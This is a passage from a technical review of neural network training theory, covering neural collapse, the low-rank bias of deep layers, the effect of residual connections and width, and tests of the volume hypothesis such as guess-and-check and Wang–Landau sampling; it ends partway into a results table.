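Ji and colleagues then applied the argument of Lyu and Li. Once the total loss is below log 2, any direction that gradient flow converges to is a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. The square is also a KKT point, so this result alone does not establish collapse. But Ji and colleagues also showed that every arrangement except the best one is a saddle, meaning that some small change that keeps the total norm fixed lowers the loss. For the square, one such change raises one pair of opposite corners above the plane and lowers the other pair by the same amount. At a height of 0.71, the four points form a regular tetrahedron. The loss falls in proportion to the height squared, so its slope at height zero is zero, and gradient flow that starts exactly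 in the plane stays there.

Ji and colleagues suggest using SGD to guarantee escape from such saddles, but batch noise would not help in this example. The gradients of the weights are combinations of the features, and the gradients of the features are combinations of the weights, so every batch keeps both in the plane. The plane is an invariant set of the kind that Chen and colleagues describe. Noise in every direction would let the model escape, and random initial weights almost never lie exactly in such a plane.

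### Convergence to collapse without weight decay

Until recently, no one had proved whether gradient flow with cross-entropy converges to neural collapse. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved in *Diagonalizing the Softmax* that it does in the unconstrained features model when the number of classes is a power of two and training starts from a special family of weights.

From such a start, training only changes the K − 1 singular values of the matrix of scores. With four classes there are three, one for each way of splitting the classes into two pairs. The gap between the correct score and another class's score is proportional to the sum of the singular values whose splits separate the two classes. The tetrahedron has three equal singular values, while the square has two equal ones and a third that is zero. Each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so one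 that starts at zero stays there and the square remains a square. If all the singular values start above zero, their shares of the total always become equal eventually, which is neural collapse.

The proof follows a single quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal shares and the actual ones:

D = average of log(s̄/sᵢ), where sᵢ is the share of singular value i and s̄ = 1/(K − 1).

D is zero only when all the shares are equal. It falls at a rate proportional to the plain average of e^(−m) over the score gaps m, minus the average of e^(−m) weighted by m. Large gaps have small values of e^(−m), so the weighted average never exceeds the plain one, and D never rises. Other natural measures can rise. For example, with eight or more classes, the sum of squared differences between the shares and equal shares can rise for a long time, because the model first approaches a low-rank arrangement.

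Convergence can also take far longer than any real training run. Suppose two of the three singular values for four classes start at 1 and the third at 0.001, scaled so that each score gap is twice the sum of the relevant pair of singular values. The initial loss is then about 0.25 per example. Garrod and colleagues' equations imply that by the time the third singular value is half as large as the others, the loss is below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰. A theorem about the limit therefore cannot explain why real networks get close to collapse within a few hundred epochs.

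The initialisation explains collapse better. Garrod and colleagues showed that when the weights and features start as tiny random numbers, the scores approximate the collapsed arrangement while still small. The approximation improves with smaller initial values and more features per example. For ten classes and 512 features, a random-matrix estimate puts the singular values within about 30% of their average at that stage. A wide last layer with small initial values therefore begins the slow part of training close to collapse, even without batch noise.

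### Weight decay makes collapse the optimum

Adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights and features gives the loss a finite minimum and makes the collapsed solutions its global optima. According to Ji and colleagues, related work proved this for cross-entropy and showed that every other critical point is a saddle. Implicit bias is then not needed to explain collapse, since any method that minimises the penalised loss will reach a collapsed solution.

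The features of a class must coincide, because any solution with spread inside a class can be improved. For fixed last-layer weights, cross-entropy is a convex function of the features, so replacing every feature vector in a class by the class mean cannot raise the average loss. The replacement also lowers the penalty, because the sum of squared lengths falls by the sum of squared distances from the mean. The class means end up symmetric because, as before, this arrangement gives the largest margin for its norm.

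The usual version of the model penalises features, while weight decay in a real network penalises the weights of every layer. The two penalties are related but not equivalent, so a proof about real training has to include the layers that produce the features.

### Proofs for whole networks

*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník et al., 2024) proves that neural collapse occurs under full-batch gradient descent with weight decay and a squared loss. The first layer must have at least as many units as there are training examples, no layer after the second may be wider than the one before it, and at least the last two layers must be linear. The proof also requires smooth activations and a suitable initialisation.

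In the first phase of training, the loss falls close to zero. In the second, weight decay of strength λ balances the linear layers over order 1/(ηλ) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Layers are balanced when WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁.

If a network fits its targets and its final two layers are balanced, all images of a class have the same last-layer features. Two images of the same class produce the same output, so their features can differ only in directions that the final weight matrix maps to zero. Because the layers are balanced, the lower one produces nothing in those directions. Persistent gradient noise can also balance layers, as in the two-weight example, but the proof doesn't need it.

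The other properties require that the product of the linear layers not stretch some directions much more than others. When the layers are balanced, each contributes an equal factor to any such difference. If the product stretches one direction 16 times as much as another, each of four linear layers does so by a factor of 2, and each of eight by a factor of 1.4. Jacot and colleagues bounded the overall difference near a global optimum of the penalised loss and at solutions that are stable with large steps, where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η. Large steps can therefore contribute to collapse without any batch noise. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the class means became more symmetric as the number of linear layers grew, while the shrinkage within classes depended little on that number.

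Balance isn't essential either. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) studied a three-layer network with its first two layers in the mean-field limit of infinite width and a linear third layer. They proved that the features of each class nearly coincide wherever the squared loss is small and the weight distribution of the first two layers is close to stationary, because the features there are approximately a fixed function of the labels.

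Training in this model provably reaches such points. The training includes weight decay and random noise, but the noise is Gaussian with equal strength in every direction and does not come from batches. The proof covers only the first of the four properties. In an experiment on MNIST, the last layer was held fixed, which kept the layers unbalanced, and the spread within classes still fell to a low value.

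### Looking for an effect of batch noise

None of these proofs needs batch noise, so last-layer collapse in a network trained with SGD is not evidence that the noise affected the outcome. In noise-free simulations, Ji and colleagues ran plain gradient descent without weight decay for 100,000 steps on the unconstrained features model with five classes, and every measure of distance from collapse fell.

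They also trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 without weight decay on MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The measures of collapse generally fell in these runs too, although in some the variation in the lengths of the classifier's weight vectors stayed low and flat. Weight decay is therefore not necessary for approximate collapse in real networks. All these runs used SGD with batches of 128, so they do not show what the same networks would do with full-batch training.

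The evidence from varying the batch size is harder to interpret. *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* (2023) includes such a test for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to related images and different features to others. Collapse was nearly complete in several settings with batches of 64, but occurred in only one of them with batches of 32. Because the network learns to tell each image apart from others in its batch, changing the batch size changes the loss as well as the noise. The result is therefore not clear evidence against the idea that small batches promote collapse.

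Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) give a hint in the other direction. A footnote in their *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* says that adding randomness, such as dropout, often sped up collapse in preliminary runs. Dropout switches off random units during training, so its noise differs from the noise from sampling batches. Chen and colleagues varied the batch size in ordinary classifiers, but they counted independent units throughout the network and did not measure the spread of last-layer features.

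Isolating the effect of SGD's noise would require training the same classifier with batch sizes up to the full data set, while holding weight decay and the number of steps, rather than epochs, fixed.

### How far collapse goes, and what happens on new data

Real networks approach collapse to very different degrees. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the original experiments, the variation within classes was about 10⁻⁴ of the variation between classes on MNIST but exceeded it on ImageNet. The ImageNet features therefore moved toward collapse but did not come near it.

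Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, attribute such shortfalls partly to the layers below. If the features a few layers earlier are far from collapsed, the remaining layers cannot rearrange them arbitrarily. They model this by forcing the features to stay near a given starting matrix, and prove that training then reduces the spread within classes but need not eliminate it.

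The results above concern training images. Hui and colleagues asked whether the features of new images also collapse, and distinguished a strong and a weak version of the claim. In the strong version, the features of every new image land on the point for its most probable class. This cannot hold in general, because a network trained on as few as ten images would then be a perfect classifier. In the weak version, the features of every new image land on one of the K points, possibly the wrong one.

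Neither version held in their experiments. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image data sets, using SGD with a batch size of 128, until the training loss was close to zero. The spread of the training features became small in most cases but not all, while the spread of the test features stayed substantial in every case.

When Hui and colleagues increased the training set for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the training features became less concentrated, which may reflect the finite length of the runs. The test features became more concentrated, which agrees with a theorem in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) that bounds the gap between the spread on the training data and the spread on the whole population. The bound shrinks like one over the square root of the number of examples per class, so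 four times as much data halves it.

Collapse on the training data is also neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions. A network trained for less than one epoch has neither fitted its data nor collapsed, yet it can match the test accuracy of one that has done both. A network could also collapse perfectly on its training images and classify new ones at random. Wu and Mondelli proved that collapse and a vanishing test error can occur together, but only for classes that a linear rule separates with a margin.

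Strong collapse can remove useful information. Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, saved copies at different stages, and then retrained each copy to tell apart the eight original classes involved. Copies whose features had collapsed more reached lower accuracy on the new task. In the extreme case with all ten classes, if every image maps to one of two points, with five classes at each, no classifier built on those features can exceed 20% accuracy.

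## Neural collapse in deeper layers of wide networks

Neural collapse can extend below a classifier's last layer. In deep neural collapse, each of the last few layers maps all the training images of a class to nearly the same point and spreads the class points symmetrically. In layers without skip connections, extra depth favours solutions whose class points span fewer dimensions than collapse requires, but extra width makes training more likely to end in collapse.

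Most of the theory uses a deeper version of the unconstrained features model. The features of the training images are still free variables, but they pass through L weight matrices instead of one, so in the linear version the scores are a product of L + 1 trained matrices. Other versions apply a ReLU between the matrices. With L = 1, collapse gives the largest margin and, under weight decay, the lowest loss.

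### Why depth favours low rank

Weight decay penalises a product of many matrices almost in proportion to its rank. If M matrices together stretch one direction by a factor s, the sum of their squared weights is smallest when each stretches it by s^(1/M), which gives M·s^(2/M). With two matrices this is 2s, so making the direction 100 times as strong multiplies the sum by 100. With ten matrices it multiplies the sum by only about 2.5. Adding a second direction of the same strength doubles the sum in both cases, so strengthening a few directions in a deep model adds less to the penalty than using more of them. *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) gives this as the reason that collapse stops being the best solution in deep models.

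Depth favours low rank even without weight decay. Under cross-entropy the weights then grow without limit, and what matters is how large a margin they produce for their size. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, showed that low-rank matrices carry more of their norm through a product. Give each of the L + 1 matrices a norm of 1, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a matrix has r equal singular values, each one is 1/√r. When the directions of neighbouring matrices line up, the product has r singular values of r^(−(L+1)/2), and its norm is r^(−L/2). A collapsed solution for K classes has rank K − 1, so its scores are smaller than those of a rank-r solution by a factor of

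((K − 1)/r)^(L/2).

For 10 classes, rank 2 and L = 3, this is 4.5^1.5, or about 9.5.

Larger scores do not guarantee a larger margin, because low-rank arrangements place the classes closer together. For example, ten classes can form five pairs, with the two classes of each pair pointing in opposite directions and different pairs at right angles, which gives rank 5. They can also lie evenly spaced around a circle, 36° apart, which gives rank 2. The table shows the combined effect for one example per class, measured as the smallest gap between the correct score and any other score, as a multiple of the gap that a collapsed solution reaches with weights of the same size.

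| Weight matrices above the features (L) | Five opposite pairs (rank 5) | Circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 2.92 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 150 |

At L = 3, the circle's scores are 9.5 times as large as those of the collapsed arrangement, but its margin is still about a quarter smaller. The paired arrangement already beats collapse at L = 2.

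Garrod and colleagues proved that collapse does not have the largest margin in the linear model when L = 2 with at least six classes, or when L is at least 3 with at least four classes. Collapse remains a local optimum, so gradient flow can still converge to it. As L goes to infinity, the circle becomes the best arrangement among solutions with identical features within each class, equal feature lengths and a symmetric score matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The circle is also the best arrangement for a shallow model with two-dimensional features, so great depth has a similar effect to a narrow layer. Runs with L = 10 that reached rank 2 formed a circle, although they began with a long phase of weak weight decay.

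Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, had already proved that collapse is not optimal under weight decay for the same combinations of depth and number of classes. They also showed that if weight decay weakens fast enough as layers are added, all but at most two singular values of the best score matrix, scaled to unit norm, are zero or shrink exponentially with depth.

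### A solution with lower loss than collapse

Súkeník and colleagues constructed an explicit low-rank solution for the model with ReLUs, a squared loss and weight decay. Their model has no bias terms, so collapse makes the class means orthogonal, and with ten classes the collapsed solution has rank 10 in every layer.

For ten classes, the construction uses five dots and the ten lines that join them in pairs, with one line for each class. The middle layers have one group of units for each dot, and a class activates the two groups at the ends of its line. The ten class points therefore span only five dimensions. All the activations are positive or zero, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.

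The output still has to separate ten classes, and the last ReLU makes this possible. Each unit in the last hidden layer also corresponds to a line. It subtracts the activations of the two dots on its line and adds those of the other three. Up to scale, its input is −2 for the class with the same line, 0 for a class whose line shares one dot with it, and 2 for a class whose line shares none. These inputs still have rank 5, but the ReLU changes each −2 to 0, which raises the rank to 10.

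Súkeník and colleagues proved that this kind of solution has a lower loss than collapse when L is at least 4 and there are at least six classes, or when L is 3 and there are at least ten, if every layer has at least as many units as there are classes. The ratio of the two losses shrinks at least as fast as K^(−(L−3)/(2(L+1))) as the number of classes K grows. For L = 4 this is K^(−0.1), and at that rate a hundred times as many classes reduces the ratio by about a third. With 6 and 15 classes, gradient descent found similar solutions with slightly lower loss, so the construction is not always optimal. Collapse remains optimal in this model with two classes or with L = 2.

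In ten runs of the simplified model with L = 4, ten classes and layers of 30 units, the intermediate layers had ranks of 5 to 8, whereas collapse requires rank 10. The training loss was below that of the collapsed solution and close to that of the construction. In a few runs, the class points had the same arrangement as in the construction. Deeper models had even lower ranks. With 15 classes and L = 7, the early layers had rank 3.

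Under weight decay, deep collapse and low-rank solutions differ in loss. Where a low-rank solution has the lower loss, a run that ends in collapse has not reached a global optimum. Collapse is then a result of the training dynamics, but it is not implicit bias in the strict sense, which means selection among global optima.

The same effect appeared in image classifiers, though mostly under heavy weight decay. Súkeník and colleagues attached fully connected layers to ResNet-20, a small residual network, and trained the whole network with weight decay on every layer. With five of these layers, the third had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST, whereas neural collapse would give rank 10. The weight decay was 0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for MNIST, about 160 and 80 times the setting that Papyan and colleagues used on these data sets. On CIFAR-10, the rank fell below 10 only with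 strong weight decay.

### Features within a class still converge

Low rank conflicts with the symmetric spread of the class means, but not with the collapse of each class to a single point, because replacing a class's features with their mean cannot increase the number of directions the features span. Súkeník and colleagues proved that all the last-layer features of a class coincide at every global optimum of their model. All of their experiments ended at solutions with this property.

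Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* that, with weight decay, the connection also runs the other way, from tightly clustered classes to low-rank weights. At a stationary point of training, weight decay exactly balances the gradient of the unpenalised loss, so each weight matrix is a multiple of that gradient. If the features in some layer take only K distinct values, one per class, then all examples of a class contribute the same rank-one matrix to the gradient in each later layer. The gradients there therefore have rank at most K, and so do the weights.

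When the features within each class are tightly clustered but not perfectly collapsed, the distance from each later weight matrix to the nearest matrix of rank K is at most a constant times the within-class variance, divided by the weight decay strength. The bound therefore becomes loose when weight decay is weak. It also gives only an upper limit on rank, which both full collapse and the low-rank alternatives satisfy.

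Within-class spread shrinks less per layer in wider networks, at least in linear ones. In *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a network's most probable features under a Bayesian model with a Gaussian prior on the weights. If the inputs are symmetric across classes and across examples within each class, every layer multiplies the ratio of within-class to between-class spread by the same factor, roughly 1 − r/N, where N is the width and r depends on the data and the architecture. With r = 16 and N = 256, 16 layers would leave about 37% of the initial ratio.

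At large width, the total reduction depends on depth and width only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Gawade and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent with added Gaussian noise and found that the networks followed the predicted factor after a slower decrease in the first few layers. The law does not predict how the class points spread out, because its assumptions about the inputs already make these points symmetric.

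### Wider models and the worse solution

A wider model can represent every solution that a narrower one can, so extra width cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. But in experiments by Súkeník and colleagues, extra width made training end at a higher loss. With L = 4 and ten classes, narrow models usually found low-rank solutions, and collapse became more common as width increased. Weaker weight decay also made higher-rank solutions more likely.

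Garrod and Keating saw the same trend in the linear model with cross-entropy, L = 2 and ten classes. Across ten runs per setting, collapse was unlikely in narrow models and became more common as width increased. Many runs ended between the two extremes, with ranks from 5 to 9. In these solutions, some classes formed a smaller collapsed arrangement and the rest formed opposite pairs.

Batch noise does not explain these results, because the main experiments in the simplified model used full-batch gradient descent. Súkeník and colleagues ran 200,000 full-batch steps in their experiments with many layers or classes. Garrod and Keating trained their image classifiers with batches of 10,000 from 50,000 images to stay close to full-batch training. Other batch sizes also gave low-rank solutions when weight decay was strong. Noise might still affect which solution training reaches, since smaller batches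 lowered the rank of the weights in the networks of Galanti and colleagues, but neither the low-rank effect of depth nor the effect of width requires noise.

Garrod and Keating attributed the width effect to the shape of the loss surface. They first proved that gradient descent can stop at collapse even though solutions with lower loss exist. When weight decay is weak enough, some collapsed solutions are critical points whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so no small movement away from them lowers the loss to second order.

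Garrod and Keating then compared the dimensions of the families of solutions. Many settings of the weights produce the same scores, because the directions that carry the signal through a hidden layer can point anywhere in that layer. A solution of rank r uses r such directions, and in a layer of width d the dimension of the set of possible orientations grows roughly in proportion to rd. The collapsed family uses K − 1 directions, so its dimension grows faster with width than that of any family of lower rank. They proved that the ratio of its dimension to that of a rank-r family rises steadily with width towards (K − 1)/r. For ten classes and r = 5, the limit is 1.8.

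Flatness does not separate the two families in the same way. Garrod and Keating compared the Hessians of collapse and the paired arrangement by their trace, largest eigenvalue and sum of squared entries. As weight decay goes to zero, both solutions become arbitrarily flat, so at any fixed step size gradient descent can remain at either one once weight decay is weak enough. The ratio of their sharpness approaches a constant that need not be 1, so one solution may still be somewhat flatter than the other.

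The dimension count is a heuristic, as Garrod and Keating acknowledge, because a set of solutions can have many dimensions and still attract few starting points. They also found low-rank solutions at widths where the collapsed family already had the larger dimension. Explaining why width matters requires following training from its start, and they suggested that a random start might first push the scores towards the collapsed pattern.

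### The first steps of a wide network

Garrod and colleagues tested that idea without weight decay, where the outcome depends entirely on the path of training. Their theory uses gradient flow, so it includes no batch noise.

They first followed training from the special starting weights used in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, from which only the singular values of the score matrix change. Let a be one of them, produced by L + 1 matrices that each contribute a^(1/(L+1)). The gradient for one matrix contains the product of the other L, which is a^(L/(L+1)). A change in that matrix affects the scores through the same product again, so near zero

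da/dt ≈ a^(2L/(L+1)).

With L = 1, the exponent is 1 and all singular values grow at the same percentage rate. With more layers, the exponent exceeds 1, so larger singular values grow at a faster percentage rate, which Garrod and colleagues call a rich-get-richer effect. For example, if L = 3 and two singular values start at 0.02 and 0.01, the smaller reaches only about 0.027 by the time the larger reaches 0.1, so the ratio between them grows from 2 to about 3.7. Over a long run of this kind, a few singular values become much larger than the rest, and the scores approach low rank.

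This effect makes the collapsed direction, in which all the singular values are equal, unstable for small weights. Garrod and colleagues proved that it becomes stable only when the weights are large enough for the correct class's score to exceed each other class's score by more than K(L − 1)/(L + 1). For 16 classes and L = 3, this threshold is 8, where the loss per example is only about 0.005. With L = 1 the threshold is zero, so collapse is stable throughout training.

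Some low-rank directions are also stable once the weights are large, and a run can settle into one of them if its singular values are unequal when it enters the later phase of training. In the shallow model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from collapse never increases from these starting points, but when L is above 1 it grows without limit along some paths.

In deep models, as in the shallow one, a wide random initialisation makes the singular values nearly equal, which counteracts the effect. When the initial weights are tiny, the network gives each of the K classes about the same probability. The loss then pushes each example's correct score up by 1 − 1/K and its other scores down by 1/K, which is exactly the collapsed pattern. But the scores change only through the weights, and the random matrices in a narrow network distort this pattern. Wide random matrices nearly preserve lengths and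 angles, so they leave it almost intact.

Garrod and colleagues proved that, in the joint limit of infinite width and vanishing initial weights, the first movement of the scores is proportional to the collapsed arrangement. The rich-get-richer effect then has only small differences between singular values to amplify. In the example with L = 3, a 5% lead at a size of 0.01 grows only to about 16% by the time the larger singular value reaches 0.1. The network can therefore reach the phase where collapse is stable while its singular values are still close together.

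Simulations supported each step of this account. As the width increased, the first movement of the scores came closer to the collapsed pattern, the scores were closer to it after brief training, and the rank at the end of training was higher. The theorem covers only the first instant of training and gives no width at which collapse becomes likely. When training started from the special weights, larger initial values led to a higher final rank, because training spent less time in the phase where small differences grow.

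Unlike the dimension count, this explanation does not depend on weight decay, and it describes the path that training takes. It may also help to explain the results with weight decay, because the early push towards collapse comes from the data loss, but Garrod and colleagues did not prove this.

### Tests with ResNet-20 and the link to accuracy

Garrod and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with fully connected ReLU layers on top, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 and no weight decay. They trained for 4,000 epochs on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, with batches of 10,000 from 50,000 images. In five runs per setting, they measured the effective rank of the average scores for each class. Effective rank counts singular values by their share of the total, so nine equal values give 9, while nine values dominated by two give a figure closer to 2.

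With a single layer on top, the effective rank was about 9 on both data sets, as collapse requires. It fell as the number of 50-unit layers increased from one to eight, and with three layers it generally rose as the width increased from 50 to 200 units. The low-rank effect was stronger on MNIST, the easier task, as Súkeník and colleagues had found with weight decay.

The effective rank describes only the class averages, so the results do not establish that features within a class coincide as closely as they do under weight decay. In the experiments of *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026), networks reached small values on the standard measures of collapse only with coupled weight decay, which adds the penalty to the gradient before the optimiser processes it. Decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights in a separate step. Training without a penalty may therefore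 arrange the class averages symmetrically but still leave considerable spread around them.

Among 45 of the MNIST models, those with lower effective rank generally had lower test accuracy. But the models also differed in depth and width, which could affect accuracy for other reasons. Rank alone is also an unreliable guide to accuracy because, as Garrod and colleagues note, an untrained network can have a high effective rank and predict badly.

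They attribute the pattern to collapse giving a larger margin relative to the size of the scores. Relative to the size of the weights, however, the low-rank solutions have the larger margin once the network is deep enough. The MNIST results thus favour collapse, which the maximum-margin theory of gradient flow ranks below the low-rank solutions. In these networks, a bias towards the largest margin for a given weight norm would not by itself explain good predictions.

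### Residual connections restore collapse

The low-rank results concern layers without skip connections, where each matrix has to carry the whole signal. In the networks that put fully connected layers on top of ResNet-20, the low rank appeared in the fully connected layers. Most of the networks in which Papyan and colleagues first observed collapse had skip connections. Garrod and colleagues point out that VGG, which has none, came least close to collapse.

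Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, showed why skip connections can make such a difference. A residual block can pass a signal on with all its weights at zero, whereas a plain layer needs weights of size 1 to keep a direction at its current strength. The table gives the smallest sum of squared weights that increases a single number tenfold. With weights of size x, the one-weight residual block multiplies its input by 1 + x and the two-weight block by 1 + x².

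| Layers or blocks | Plain layers | Residual blocks with one weight | Residual blocks with two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 | 18 |
| 10 | 15.8 | 0.67 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 104.7 | 0.054 | 4.7 |

In a deep plain network, each direction the signal uses adds to the weight penalty in every layer, which causes the preference for low rank. In a residual network with one weight matrix per block, the penalty for rearranging the features goes to zero as blocks are added. The network can then move its features almost anywhere with negligible penalty, much as the unconstrained features model assumes, and only the last layer's weights still carry a significant penalty.

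Súkeník and colleagues proved that every global optimum of residual networks and transformers with layer normalisation, which rescales each feature vector to a fixed length, approaches full collapse as the number of blocks goes to infinity. The theorem covers cross-entropy and squared loss with a fixed strength of weight decay. The distance from full collapse shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of blocks, up to logarithmic factors. The result also holds for any fixed number of layers at the end of the network, so these networks can have deep collapse at their lowest loss.

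The theorem's assumptions about the data are weak. For residual networks, the training inputs must all be different, and for transformers, identical contexts must always have the same label. Classification tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive can satisfy the condition for transformers, but predicting the next word of ordinary text does not, because the same context can be followed by different words.

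Many practical residual networks have two weight matrices per block, and the guarantee for them is weaker. The weight-decay penalty on their blocks levels off as depth grows instead of vanishing (last column of the table). Súkeník and colleagues proved the same result for these networks only when weight decay in the blocks shrinks faster than one over the logarithm of the number of blocks. They also gave a data set on which, with fixed weight decay, the optimum does not approach collapse.

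The experiments also used networks with 2 to 34 blocks and 64 units per layer, trained from five random starts per setting for 5,000 epochs. The measures of collapse improved with depth for residual networks and vision transformers on images, and for transformers on film reviews. Some transformer runs were unstable, and the results include only those that converged. The tests with two matrices per block reduced weight decay in proportion to depth, so they don't show what happens at a fixed weight decay. Because the theorem describes the lowest-loss solutions of a penalised objective, collapse in these networks can follow from weight decay and architecture, without any implicit bias of SGD.

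## Would random sampling find the same solutions?

The volume hypothesis also attributes good predictions on new data mostly to the architecture rather than SGD. It holds that solutions that generalise well fill most of the low-loss region of parameter space, so a random draw from that region would usually find one. SGD then succeeds because it is more likely to reach solutions that occupy more volume, much as Garrod and Keating's dimension count explains why wide networks collapse. The rival view is that good solutions are rare and gradient training has to select them.

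Researchers compare the two views by drawing random networks that fit the training data and checking whether they predict new data as well as trained networks do. This compares the functions the networks compute, not their weights. In the two-weight example, the low-loss region is a thin band around the curve ab = 1, and its width in the b direction is proportional to 1/a. If both weights must lie between −10 and 10, about 55% of random points in the band have a sharpness above 8, whereas SGD with fresh label noise drifts to a sharpness of 2. Random sampling and SGD therefore favour different weights here, but the same function. The band's area also grows without limit as the allowed range of weights widens, so the hypothesis needs a stated range or distribution for the weights.

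### Guess-and-check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, proposed the hypothesis and tested it with a procedure called guess-and-check. It draws all the weights at random, keeps the network only if it classifies every training example correctly, and repeats. The kept networks are a fair sample of the solutions that fit the data, and the share of draws kept estimates how much volume those solutions occupy.

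With few training examples, guess-and-check reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's. So did Pattern Search, an optimiser that does not compute gradients. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

Guess-and-check is feasible only for tiny training sets. A function that labelled examples by coin toss would fit n two-class labels with probability 1/2ⁿ, so fitting 16 examples would take about 65,000 draws and fitting 32 would take about 4.3 billion. With ten classes, 30 examples would take about 10³⁰ draws. Real networks do not behave exactly like coin tosses, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

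### A better start for SGD

SGD's test accuracy in this comparison depends on its initial weights. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used SGD and guess-and-check to produce 2,000 copies each of LeNet, a small convolutional network, that fitted 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When every weight started between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiments, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%.

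The change made no difference to guess-and-check, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number rescales the network's scores without changing the predicted class. It matters for SGD because large weights produce large scores, so the cross-entropy loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network classifies every example correctly, and training almost stops while the margin is still small. With smaller weights, training continues and the margin keeps growing, as the theory of margin maximisation predicts.

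Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted the data, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, and they ended up much like networks trained from an ordinary start. With so few examples, the solutions SGD finds occupy only a small part of the region that fits the data. The runs used no weight decay or data augmentation, so neither can explain the difference. But every run used batches of two, so the comparison does not separate the effect of batch noise from the bias of gradient descent itself.

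The two studies also disagree about the effect of width, partly because they normalised the loss differently. Chiang and colleagues calculated it after dividing the scores by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). This is a poor way to compare networks of different widths, because a layer's Frobenius norm can grow with width even if the layer doesn't stretch its input any more. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix that only rotates its input has a Frobenius norm of 10. On this measure, random networks with the same normalised loss appeared to improve with width. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how steeply the scores change with the input, the trend reversed.

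Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which needs no normalisation. As networks became wider, the accuracy of random networks and the share of draws that fitted the data stayed about the same, while SGD's accuracy and margin improved. Extra depth lowered the accuracy of random networks, and SGD's accuracy fell or stayed level. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They tested LeNet, fully connected and small residual networks on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with at most 32 training examples.

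### Measuring volume on larger training sets

Methods from statistical physics can measure volumes that random draws would never hit. Physicists calculate the density of states, which counts the arrangements of a system at each energy. For a neural network, the analogous quantity is the volume of parameter space at each combination of training and test performance, and the logarithm of this volume is the entropy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, calculated it for a small fully connected network that had to separate points on a spiral. Among combinations with no training error, those with the highest entropy had very high test accuracy.

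*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four tasks and networks with up to a million parameters. At low training loss, the test performance with the most volume usually matched or exceeded SGD's, which supports the volume hypothesis. The advantage of high-entropy solutions was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it faded at a width of 1,000. That fits Peleg and Hein's finding that extra width helps SGD but not random draws.

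Gradient training can even reach solutions that generalise worse than those around them. A follow-up study, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, examines grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. It compares training to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes a glass, because the optimiser gets trapped in solutions that do not generalise.

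### Networks with binary weights

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the conflicting results came from training sets of very different sizes. They studied the sizes in between, using convolutional networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. The base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one 76,282 and a wider one 151,862.

They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks that give A correct answers on the training set and Q on the test set. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and accepts a move to a network with results (A′, Q′) with probability

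min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)).

If one kind of network is 1,000 times as common as another, the algorithm accepts every move to the rare kind and only one in 1,000 of the moves back, so it spends equal time on both. Since g is unknown, the algorithm starts with a constant estimate of it. After each step, it multiplies the estimate for the current state by a factor above 1, which discourages further visits. Once it has visited all states about equally often, it reduces the factor and repeats the process until the factor is almost exactly 1. The runs with 300 or 600 examples took between 274 and 645 hours.

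The volume of networks that fit every training example is so concentrated around one test accuracy that a random draw would almost certainly have close to that accuracy. Each cell of the table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of a random draw, full-batch gradient training and small-batch gradient training, in that order.

| Data set and training examples | Base network | Deeper network | Wider network |
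|---|---|---|---|
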